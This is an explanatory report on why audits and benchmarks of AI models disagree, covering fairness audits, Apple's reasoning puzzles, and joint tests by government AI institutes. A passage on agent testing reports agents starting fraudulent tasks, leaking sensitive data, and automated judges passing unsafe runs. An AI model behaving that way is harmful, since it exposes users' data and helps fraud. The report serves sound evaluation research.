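An auditor testing the reference version would have failed the model on both measures, and one testing the 8-bit version would have passed it on both. But the 8-bit version selected many more people at the same threshold, and when Zhang and Chu removed that difference, it failed on demographic parity again. The lower precision had therefore not made the model fairer in general. Rounding was not the only cause of the change, because the serving software had already narrowed the gaps before the switch to 8 bits.

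The original failures were also doubtful. The 95% interval for the reference version's demographic-parity gap ran from 0.043 to 0.070, so a different sample of people could easily have produced a pass. Across all the models, at the thresholds Zhang and Chu had fixed in advance, 22 pass-fail verdicts had a sampling interval that contained the limit. A lower-precision format changed eight of these and none of the other 58. This is partly expected, because a gap close to the limit needs only a small change to cross it and is also likely to have an interval that contains it.

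An auditor who had reported the margin of error would already have warned readers that those verdicts were fragile. But the margin of error would not flag every fragile verdict. When Zhang and Chu tried a different threshold for the smaller language model, the 8-bit format changed a failure to a pass even though the original interval, 0.065 to 0.081, lay entirely above the limit.

Arithmetic therefore looks like a minor cause of conflicting audits. No format changed any verdict under the four-fifths rule, whereas retraining one of the small models from a different random starting point changed six of its 60 verdicts. The larger risk is that an auditor tests one version of a model and a company then runs another. If the audit is meant to cover the version that people will encounter, the auditor should test the company's own format and name it in the report.

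### What New York's audit reports leave out

Real audit reports often omit much more basic information. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find under New York's hiring law from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports.

Many readers could not have worked out what the auditor examined. The job was missing from 62% of the audits, and 86% left out the date when the employer first used the tool, which the law requires them to include. In 9% of the reports, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell whether the data came from real applicants. Another 16% used test data, and some auditors generated scores with a random-number function, which cannot show how a tool treats applicants. Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much of it,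 if any, came from the employer that published the audit.

Auditors even applied the formula differently. The law compares every group with the most-selected one, so no impact ratio should exceed 1. But 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, so the auditor must have divided by another group's rate. In one case, the auditor seems to have considered only groups that made up more than 2% of applicants. Excluding small groups can change the verdict. Suppose a tool selects 50% of a very small group, 45% of a large one and 38% of a third. The third group's ratio is 0.76 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, but 0.84 if the auditor excludes the small group.

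For tools that give applicants a score, the law requires auditors to compare how often each group scores above the median. Employers can set their cut-off anywhere, so a tool might look fair at the median but not at the cut-off an employer uses. Some reports gave results for several cut-offs, and the selection rates sometimes differed between cut-offs.

Missing demographic data created the most uncertainty. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the law has auditors leave them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much those applicants could matter. If a tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from

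s / (n + x) to (s + x) / (n + x).

Suppose 20 more people had applied to the employer in the invented case without stating their sex. If all 20 were women, the women's selection rate would be 47 / 120, or 0.39, if the tool rejected them all, and 67 / 120, or 0.56, if it selected them all. The men's rate would still be 0.60, so the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.93.

When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits, they found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, which assumes that all the unidentified applicants belong to whichever group is being examined. If they had the same demographic make-up as the other applicants, the figure would be 28%.

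The law sets no pass mark, but some auditors and vendors announced verdicts. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", even in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

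## Did reasoning models fail Apple's puzzles?

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that leading AI models could solve small versions of some classic puzzles but failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size. A comment published the same month argued that the test was at fault because some answers were too long for the models to write and some puzzles had no solution. Because Apple had published its prompts and scoring rules, a third team was able to check these objections in July by running the puzzles again.

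### What Apple tested

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested OpenAI's o3-mini, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on puzzles. They chose puzzles because they could make a puzzle larger without changing its rules.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap ends along a line with one empty space. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

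| Puzzle | Fewest moves for size n | Size at which accuracy collapsed | Moves needed at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2ⁿ − 1 | 7 to 8 disks | 127 to 255 |
| Checker Jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 checkers of each colour | 24 |
| River Crossing | No simple formula | 3 pairs | 11 |

A fourth puzzle, Blocks World, involved rearranging stacks of blocks, and accuracy on it had fallen to zero by about 30 blocks.

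The models had to list every move. A simulator then played the moves in order, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size, leaving out any that did not follow the requested format.

Shojaee and colleagues also found that the models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the point where their accuracy collapsed, with most of their token allowance unused. Giving the models a solution method in the prompt made little difference. They concluded that current approaches may be facing "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

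### Were the answers too long to write?

The comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), listed as its authors "C. Opus", which was Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, and Alex Lawsen, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Its first objection was that the models had run out of room to write out their answers.

Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Apple allowed Claude and the DeepSeek models 64,000 tokens for each answer, including the working. A 15-disk Tower of Hanoi needs 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 moves, which leaves fewer than two tokens per move. Each move in Apple's format, such as [1, 0, 2], takes perhaps ten tokens.

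| Disks | Moves | Tokens at ten per move | Share of 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

So the objection is right for 13 disks or more, where a failure shows nothing about reasoning. It may also be right for 12, because Apple told the models to include the full list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their working, and two copies would not fit in the allowance. But accuracy had already collapsed at around eight disks, where ten copies would have used less than half the allowance.

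Opus and Lawsen originally reached a different answer because they assumed that a model had to rewrite the entire list after every move. At five tokens per move, that takes 5 × (2ⁿ − 1)² tokens, or about 325,000 for eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 nevertheless solved 18% of its eight-disk puzzles within 64,000 tokens. Opus and Lawsen also miscalculated the largest possible puzzle for Claude and DeepSeek-R1, giving seven or eight disks when their formula gives six. In a corrected version, Lawsen allowed ten tokens per move, put the limit at 12 or 13 disks, and acknowledged that the models had failed well below that limit.

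Shojaee and colleagues' simulator also recorded the first wrong move, which gave them further evidence against the token explanation. In eight-disk puzzles, which take 255 moves, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50. With ten disks, it came around move 100 of 1,023. A model that had only run out of tokens would have made correct moves until it stopped.

### The puzzles with no solution

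The second objection was that Apple had set impossible puzzles. With a three-seat boat, at most five actor-agent pairs can cross the river under these rules. Apple had used a three-seat boat for every puzzle with more than three pairs, so those with six or more had no solution. Every model was bound to score zero on the unsolvable puzzles, and those scores could not show anything about the models.

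Opus and Lawsen went further and said that Apple had marked models down for correctly recognising that the puzzles were impossible. They gave no example of a model recognising this. Apple's format required a list of moves, so Apple might have excluded a reply that said only "there is no solution" from its analysis.

In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They explained the first change by saying that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at six pairs, which is an evasive way to describe unsolvable puzzles. However, they were right that their main result did not depend on those puzzles. Most models had already failed with three pairs and a two-seat boat, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 crossings, and often made their first mistake by the fourth crossing.

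The third objection was that the models could solve the Tower of Hanoi in a different format. Opus and Lawsen asked them for a short Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They reported very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but acknowledged that they had run too few trials to estimate it reliably. They also said they had tested "the same models" as Apple, although only one of the four they named, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was in Apple's study.

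In a post that Kellogg (2025) quotes in *Bluesky Thread*, Lawsen said the comment was intended as "obvious satire". Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed it as an "error-ridden joke". That is a fair description of the token calculation, and the comment's reference list also gives Apple's paper the identifier of the paper that introduced DeepSeek-R1. But the impossible puzzles were a real flaw in Apple's test, even if the comment was satire.

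### What the third team found

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues reran the two most disputed puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each setting.

For the Tower of Hanoi, the model had to give only a few moves at a time, and each new request started from the position it had reached. No single answer was long, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Performance got worse when two copies of the model took turns, and the copies often moved disks back and forth without making progress. These results are good evidence that output limits were not the main cause of failure at that size.

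In the rerun, Gemini was asked for only a few moves at a time, but its tokens per request still fell once the puzzles became too hard for it. This is some evidence against the explanation that models write less on harder puzzles because the full answer would be too long.

For River Crossing, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles. Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and three seats. The larger puzzle takes 197 crossings but almost no planning. One pair can stay with the boat and ferry the other 99 across one pair at a time, so every actor is always with their own agent. With three seats this is impossible, and the player has to split pairs up without breaking the rule.

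Dellibarda Varela and colleagues concluded that Apple's River Crossing failures came from testing unsolvable puzzles. Their results do not support this, because Apple's models had also failed on the solvable puzzle with three pairs. Gemini had little difficulty with the two-seat boat, but the team had changed both the model and the set of puzzles, so it could not tell which made the difference. Rerunning Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the solvable puzzles would have been a better test. In their discussion, the team also mistakenly describes puzzles with more than five pairs and a three-seat boat as having many solutions, after explaining earlier that they have none.

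### Small errors add up

Asking for a few moves at a time removes the length limit, but the model must still get every move right. If it has a 99% chance of making each move correctly, its chance of finishing is 0.99 raised to the number of moves. That is 73% for five disks, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and about 0.003% for ten. Accuracy collapses as disks are added, even though the model is equally reliable on every move.

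*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model that truly reasons should get worse gradually as puzzles grow, whereas one that relies on pattern matching should fail abruptly. But the paper also gives the formula above, under which a steady error rate produces an abrupt failure. Researchers therefore can't tell from the shape of the curve whether a model is reasoning or matching patterns.

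A constant error rate doesn't explain everything Apple saw. Claude sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but got past move 100 with 10. When Shojaee and colleagues turned off the randomness in how DeepSeek-R1 chose its words, it failed slightly sooner, so the errors were not just caused by random word choice.

### How newer models have done

Later experiments show that the point of collapse depends heavily on the model and on the software around it. In Su, Marques and colleagues' *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), a model still collapsed on Tower of Hanoi when it made one move at a time and saw the resulting position before choosing the next. But *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reported a complete solution for 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Its system used separate model calls for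 each move and chose the move by a vote among several answers.

In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini on its own solved 73% of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles. This figure is an average over puzzles of increasing size, so it does not show at what size the failures began.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, explained why voting works better on some puzzles than others. They gave the models the best strategy and asked for one move per call. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini had at most an 8% chance of error on any move, so the correct move would usually win a vote. In Checker Jumping, most moves were easy, but the models got a few wrong more than half the time, and more votes didn't correct those errors. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved 96% of puzzles with 16 checkers of each colour but none with 15.

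Pushkin and Abbé's remedy was to have the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed, and to combine the plans it made from neighbouring positions. GPT-5.2 then solved every puzzle with 13 to 16 checkers of each colour and 80% of those with 17, which take 323 moves. The models Apple tested had failed on puzzles that take 24 moves, though they had much less help.

In April 2026, Utsho and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine kinds of puzzle. They still found that accuracy dropped sharply, often by more than 50%, once puzzles exceeded a certain size, which varied by kind. None of these experiments covers the models released in autumn 2026, so they do not show whether or where the strongest current models would fail.

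### Does writing out moves measure reasoning?

Reruns can establish whether a puzzle is solvable, whether its answer fits within a model's output limit and where the model makes its first mistake. But Apple wanted to learn about reasoning, and its score records whether a model wrote every move correctly. Drawing conclusions about reasoning from that score takes a separate argument that reruns can't supply, and METR's time horizons have the same problem.

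Shojaee and colleagues compared their test to a maths exam in which students must integrate by hand. Software could produce the answer, but the teacher wants to know whether the student understands. They also pointed out that programs for these puzzles are widely available, so a model may have memorised one.

Lawrence Chan of METR, who reproduced some of Apple's results before writing *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, took the opposite view. The Decoder reported that Chan argued a model shows a working understanding of the Tower of Hanoi if it can explain the method and write a program that carries it out. Chan also questioned judging the model alone, since even ordinary chatbots can run code.

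Each side is right about the weakness of the other's test. A model may write a program for a famous puzzle from memory, and listing 255 moves tests carefulness as much as understanding. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) showed that models can fail at long tasks even when they have the knowledge and the plan, and can do any single step almost perfectly. Apple's own experiment with the Tower of Hanoi points the same way. Giving the models the method didn't help, as it should have if they had failed because they couldn't find it.

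Apple ran the same experiment on Checker Jumping and said that the models only had to execute the steps. But the method it supplied was to try each possible move and backtrack from dead ends, so the models still had to search. The result is therefore weaker evidence about whether models can follow instructions than Apple claimed.

River Crossing with three pairs is Apple's best evidence of a failure to reason. The solution takes only 11 moves, so neither the token limit nor a build-up of small errors convincingly explains the failure, and Opus and Lawsen classed the puzzle as one that requires search. Even for this puzzle, Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models might have seen few examples in training. This failure also went out of date fastest, since Gemini 2.5 Pro could handle the two-seat boat by July.

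An auditor can avoid much of this dispute by starting from how people will use the system. If a company will let the model write and run code, the auditor should allow that in the test. If the company wants the model to carry out hundreds of dependent steps that no program can do for it, the model's accuracy over a long list of moves is more relevant, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

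## Three government institutes test the same language model

In autumn 2024, three government institutes got different scores for the same language model. Apple's critics had to work out what had gone wrong from published prompts and their own reruns, but the institutes could compare their code and read each other's transcripts. On one test they found faults, and correcting them almost closed the gap between their scores, but on another there was nothing to correct.

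The AI safety institutes of the US, the UK and Singapore tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model that Meta lets anyone download and run. The exercise was a pilot for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The institutes were more interested in learning how to test together than in the model itself.

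| Institute | GSM8K (arithmetic), % | SQuAD2.0 (reading), F1 | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

### The gap that debugging closed

GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic word problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower.

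The institutes exchanged code and logs and went through the transcripts together. They found that their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on how much the model could write. Either difference can lower the score. A program written to match "18" may reject "$18.00", and a model that runs out of tokens before it finishes its working gives no answer. After the corrections, Singapore's score was 0.2 points below the US score. If Singapore ran the full standard test of 1,319 problems, about 83 more answers now counted as correct, and the remaining difference was about three problems.

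Readers could not have predicted this from the printed margins. The margins match one standard error for tests of these sizes, so 95% intervals would be about twice as wide. Even those intervals would cover only sampling error from the choice of problems. The institutes had all used the same problems, so the differences had to come from their methods, how they ran the model, or randomness in its answers. The remaining 1.6-point gap between the UK and US results may come from the UK's different worked examples, but the institutes considered the results aligned and did not investigate further.

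Joint debugging can miss errors that all the testers share, because testers look hardest at a result that stands out. If all three institutes had used the same faulty program to extract answers, they might have agreed on about 90% and had no reason to look for a fault.

### The gap that debugging could not close

SQuAD2.0 is a set of questions about short passages. Some can't be answered from the passage, so the test also shows whether a model makes up answers. The F1 score combines precision (the share of the model's answer that is correct) and recall (the share of the correct answer that the model gave).

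The US score was 9.4 points above the UK's, more than 20 times either reported margin of error. The institutes wrote different prompts to see how much the prompt mattered. The US spent extra time improving its prompt for this test, while the UK and Singapore gave only basic instructions.

The UK and US scores differed because the institutes used different prompts, and nobody had made a mistake. The UK could have matched the US score only by adopting the US prompt, which would have changed what it was measuring. The UK's 73.3 better indicates how the model responds to a simple request, while the US's 82.7 better indicates what it can do with a carefully written prompt.

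Part of the US lead may not reflect better reading at all, because F1 penalises extra words. If the correct answer is "Denver Broncos" and the model writes "Denver Broncos football team", recall is 1 but precision is only 0.5, and the F1 score is

2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67.

An instruction to use as few words as possible would raise that to 1 without improving the model's understanding of the passage. The US described its instructions only as "prescriptive", so readers can't tell how much of the lead came from this. The US also changed both the instructions and the step-by-step reasoning, so its score doesn't show how much each contributed.

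The institutes discussed reporting a distribution of scores across prompting strategies, which amounts to a small multiverse analysis. This is more honest than reporting a single figure, provided each score is listed with its prompt. The average of the three scores, 77.8, would not correspond to any particular way of using the model.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the best-practice guidance from NAAIMES, lets evaluators vary their prompts but not how they score the outputs. Under that rule, the institutes needed to agree on how to extract answers for GSM8K but could use different prompts for SQuAD2.0.

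Token limits are harder to classify. On GSM8K, a limit that cut the model off mid-solution was a fault, because the institutes wanted it to finish. But an auditor who wants to know what a model can do with a fixed number of tokens would set such a limit on purpose.

### Which settings matter for agents

*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the Network's second exercise, which studied whether results change with the language of the test. The third exercise tested AI agents, which use tools and act in several steps. Nine members took part, not including the US. The Network published the results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The full report is *International Joint Testing Exercise*, by Seah, Zheng and colleagues, who reposted it in January 2026.

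In the cybersecurity half of the exercise, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models, labelled E and F, on tasks in which an agent must find a hidden string by cracking a code or breaking into a system. They used 79 tasks from the Intercode benchmark and 40 harder ones from Cybench. The testers first ran matching baselines, then changed one setting at a time.

| Change | Result |
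|---|---|
| Raise the temperature (randomness) from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39%, and Model F's success rate was much less affected |
| Double the token limit to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Make ten attempts at each task instead of five | Little further reduction in uncertainty |
| Add instructions about reasoning to the prompt | Scores fell by up to six points, with no statistically significant effect overall |
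| Remove one of the agent's tools | A small drop, because agents usually found a way around it |

Seah and colleagues had expected the settings to matter more. But they tried only two new prompts, and their margins of error were wide, so they could have missed moderate effects.

The temperature result also shows that identical settings don't guarantee identical conditions. Model F's configuration limited it to the more likely words at each step, which probably reduced the effect of a higher temperature, while Model E had no such restriction. The report's summary of key findings swaps the two models and describes F as the one sensitive to temperature. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, repeats the mistake.

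The token results are relevant to the argument over Apple's puzzles. Doubling Model E's token limit hardly helped on Cybench, even though the model had reached the limit on about 81% of its failed attempts, because it was repeating itself. In 55% of its runs, it produced consecutive steps of reasoning that were nearly the same. More capable models may make better use of extra tokens, and NAAIMES cites UK research in which larger token budgets raised success rates on cyber tasks.

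Faults in the test caused some of the failures. A keyword search found signs of a technical problem, such as a missing file or a failed connection, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. One task's instructions gave a file's name as encrypt.txt instead of encrypt.py, and four of ten attempts failed as a result. The testers found this error by reading transcripts. Comparing scores would not have exposed it, because every institute would have used the same faulty task.

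### Automated judges and human reviewers

The other half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore ran two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Human reviewers decided whether each agent had behaved safely, and two language models judged the same records.

According to UK AISI, the judge models disagreed with the reviewers on about 23% and 28% of verdicts on average. That is enough to change an audit's conclusion. The reviewers passed the better agent on about 46% of tasks. If a judge model had disagreed with them on 23% of all tasks, always in the agent's favour, it would have passed the agent on about 69%.

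Many of the disagreements were about what counts as safe. When an agent began a harmful task but stopped to ask the user a question, the reviewers failed it for having started, while some judge models passed it because it had not finished. The judge models also made plainer errors, such as classing a request to move money out of stolen accounts as benign. They were more lenient than the reviewers in most languages but stricter in Mandarin Chinese. The reviewers sometimes disagreed among themselves about the same record, so their verdicts are an imperfect standard too.

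### Two test environments for the same tasks

In all these exercises, the testers had shared much of their material. Singapore and South Korea instead had each institute build its own environment for the same tasks. The tasks were ordinary office and customer-service work where the agent would encounter sensitive data. In one, the agent had to arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting, without revealing that its own company was considering suing.

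Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports that in the first round, the best of three models completed 39% of its runs correctly and safely in Singapore's environment but only 8% in Korea's. The institutes attributed the gap to differences in set-up and in the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools. Both institutes still ranked the three models in the same order.

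They refined the design and reported a second round in June 2026. It used 12 tasks (six from each institute) and a partly different set of models. As Baek, Noh and colleagues explain in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, each institute ran every task ten times with each model, using the same scoring criteria and judge model. The table gives the percentage of runs that met every correctness and safety criterion.

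| Model | Singapore's tasks, run in Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run in Korea | Korea's tasks, run in Singapore | Korea's tasks, run in Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7 | 15.0 | 21.4 | 20.0 |
| B | 58.3 | 35.0 | 36.4 | 31.7 |
| C | 23.3 | 26.7 | 19.2 | 18.3 |

The two environments gave the same ranking on each set of tasks, and in five of the six pairs of scores, the two scores are within five points of each other. Both institutes found that Model B was the safest overall and that no model was reliably correct and safe.

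The exception is Model B on Singapore's tasks. A buyer who required at least half of the runs to be fully correct and safe would have accepted it on Singapore's results and rejected it on Korea's. This gap has a p-value of about 0.01 in a two-proportion test, but it is the largest of six gaps, which makes it somewhat less surprising. Both institutes found the model fully safe in nearly every run (all 60 of Singapore's and 59 of Korea's 60), so the gap came from how often it did the job correctly.

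Singapore and Korea also disagreed about which model was most correct on Korea's tasks. Singapore found that Model B met 93.5% of the correctness criteria and Model A 86.4%. Korea put Model A ahead, by 90.2% to 84.5%.

One possible cause is the choice of which records to leave out, which also divided Ames and Boyd. Singapore excluded 17 runs that had reached its limit of 60 steps, while Korea excluded none. If Singapore had kept those runs and counted every criterion in them as failed, Model B's score would have dropped to 86.5%, close to Korea's figure, but Model A's would have dropped to 81.3%, further from Korea's than before. Model B would still have led, so the exclusions don't explain the reversal.

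Model B's lead in Singapore's tests came largely from one task, booking a flight through a website, on which it beat Model A by almost 70 points. The task was hard to run consistently because a language model played the user and sometimes invented facts. In one run, the simulated user confirmed a reservation that did not exist, and in another it told the agent that it would book the flight itself.

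The environments differed in several other ways. Singapore's agents talked to the simulated user directly, while Korea's had to call a tool to ask a question. Korea connected some tasks to live services, and Singapore used local copies or imitations. Baek and colleagues kept these differences to see whether the same problems appeared under different conditions. As a result, nobody can say which difference affected which score.

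The environments also affected how many of the safety criteria the institutes could test. An agent that never sends an email can't leak anything in it, so the judge marked a criterion as not applicable when the agent hadn't reached the step it covered. This happened for at most 3% of safety criteria in any of Singapore's sets of runs, but for 5% to 19% in Korea's. An auditor who reported only the percentage of safety criteria met could make an incompetent agent look careful.

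The automated judge's scores matched those of human reviewers much more often than in the earlier exercises. In the first Singapore-Korea round, they had differed on 18% of safety scores. In the second, reviewers checked a tenth of the runs, and the scores matched on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore and 95.6% in Korea. Narrow factual criteria, such as whether an email contained an API key (a password for software), probably helped. But a run counts as fully correct and safe only if it meets every criterion, so a few mismatches can affect many runs. Singapore's three mismatches affected three of the 36 runs it checked. Korea's 18 could have affected as many as half of its 36.

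NAAIMES left agent tests out of its 2026 guidance, partly because scaffolds and test environments raise additional problems. Its members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

These institutes were cooperating, so their experience is a limited guide to hostile disputes. Singapore could revise its result from 89.9% to 96.2% without losing a client or a lawsuit, and its partners were willing to share their code. No sale or regulatory decision depended on the scores, and the institutes withheld the models' names in the later exercises. Governments have since begun to test together where more is at stake. For example, UK AISI and CAISI, the successor to the US institute, have jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

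## How far DeepSeek V4 trailed the leading models

In late April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro, a language model that anyone can download and run. On 1 May CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put it about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek had estimated three to six months. Unlike the three institutes that tested Llama, which had agreed on which questions to ask, CAISI and DeepSeek relied on different sets of tests, so comparing code and transcripts would not have been enough to reconcile their estimates.

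The figure matters in the debate over US chip restrictions. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire credited US limits on China's access to chips with helping to secure a lead of about seven months, and called for tighter limits.

CAISI made the disagreement look larger than it was. It said that, according to DeepSeek's data, V4 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. But McGuire reported that DeepSeek's technical paper compared V4's reasoning and agent skills with those of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were four to five months old. CAISI thought V4 was closest to GPT-5, released in August 2025.

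### Four different gaps

The eight-month figure applies only to V4 and is roughly the age of the American model that V4 matches. Other figures measure different gaps. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Epoch AI also tracks open-weight models, which anyone can download, regardless of their country of origin.

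The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* interpreted CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap. It contrasted this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which showed a roughly constant gap.

| What the figure describes | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| V4's lag | CAISI | About 8 months |
| V4's lag | DeepSeek | 3 to 6 months |
| Average Chinese lag since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months (lowest 4, highest 14) |
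| Average open-weight lag since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Trend in the US-China gap | CAISI's chart, as The Decoder read it | Widening |
| Trend in the US-China gap | Artificial Analysis, as The Decoder read it | Roughly constant |

Most of these figures are compatible. A lag of eight months is close to Epoch AI's Chinese average and well within its range. The open-weight average covers a later and shorter period and excludes closed Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. V4's lag alone can't show the trend, because that requires measuring several models in the same way.

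Epoch AI's index doesn't settle whether CAISI or DeepSeek is right. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model released the same week as V4 and comparable to it on most public benchmarks, scored 151.6. That put it between GPT-5, which was eight months old and scored 150.0, and GPT-5.2, which was four months old and scored 153.7. The intervals around these scores are several points wide, but they all extend much further up than down, which suggests that the models share much of the uncertainty. The order of the models may therefore be more certain than the width of the intervals implies.

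Converting points into months is also difficult. The average open-weight lag of four months corresponded to an average gap of 8 points. But according to Epoch AI, the frontier of the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take seven months. The frontier moves in jumps, when companies release models, so the same gap in points can correspond to different lags in months.

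### How CAISI turned test results into one score

CAISI used a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as a question, and estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

When a model's ability θ equals a task's difficulty δ, its chance of success is 50%. In the formula, the odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's cancels the difficulty, so the ratio between them is the same on every task. CAISI rescaled the abilities so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by ten.

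| Model | Fitted score | 95% interval | Chance on a task that V4 solves half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 | 1232 to 1288 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 | 972 to 1026 | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | 772 to 828 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | 703 to 795 | 43% |

The intervals for V4 and Opus are far apart, so a different sample of similar tasks would be very unlikely to reverse their order. The intervals don't account for the choice of tests, which could reverse it.

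The method can compare models that weren't all tested on the same benchmarks. CAISI fitted 35 models to results from 16 benchmarks, although its table for V4 lists only nine. Older models took older tests, and the overlaps place all the models on one scale. But estimates based on few results are less certain. When UK AISI and CAISI placed Kimi K3 on a similar scale for hacking in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they used a single benchmark of 41 tasks and warned that the interval was wider as a result. That interval accounts for the small number of tasks, but not for the fact that they all test one skill, developing exploits.

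A single ability score also can't represent a model that is better at some things and worse at others. V4 beat Opus on all three maths tests and lost by 14 to 17 percentage points on three other tests. The fitted scores imply that Opus has about three times V4's odds of success on any task, but the largest odds ratio in the published results, on a test of abstract reasoning, is two. The fitted scores could still be right, because the overall result on a benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard tasks will understate Opus's advantage on each task. Only the task-by-task results would show how well the scores fit.

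Two accurate charts of the same results can show a constant gap or a widening one, depending on the scale. Suppose that on a set of equally hard tasks, the leaders improve from 60% to 90% while the followers improve from 50% to 80%. The gap stays at ten percentage points, but on CAISI's scale it doubles from 70 points to 141, because the ratio of the leaders' odds of success to the followers' rises from 1.5 to 2.25. This may partly explain the contrast The Decoder noticed, though Artificial Analysis also used different tests.

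CAISI wrote that the American frontier "tends to lead the PRC frontier by roughly 8 months", which sounds more like a steady lag than a growing one. It did not claim in its text that the gap was widening.

### Dropping three tests reverses the order

CAISI gave equal weight to five domains, and to each benchmark within a domain. The weights matter because, when two models attempt the same tasks, the formula always gives the higher ability score to the one with the higher weighted total of solved tasks. A weighted average of the published percentages can therefore reasonably illustrate the weights' effect, although it is not CAISI's method.

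| Domain | Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 79 | 74 | 73 |
| Software | PortBench | 60 | 44 | 41 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 91 | 90 | 87 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 63 | 46 | No result |
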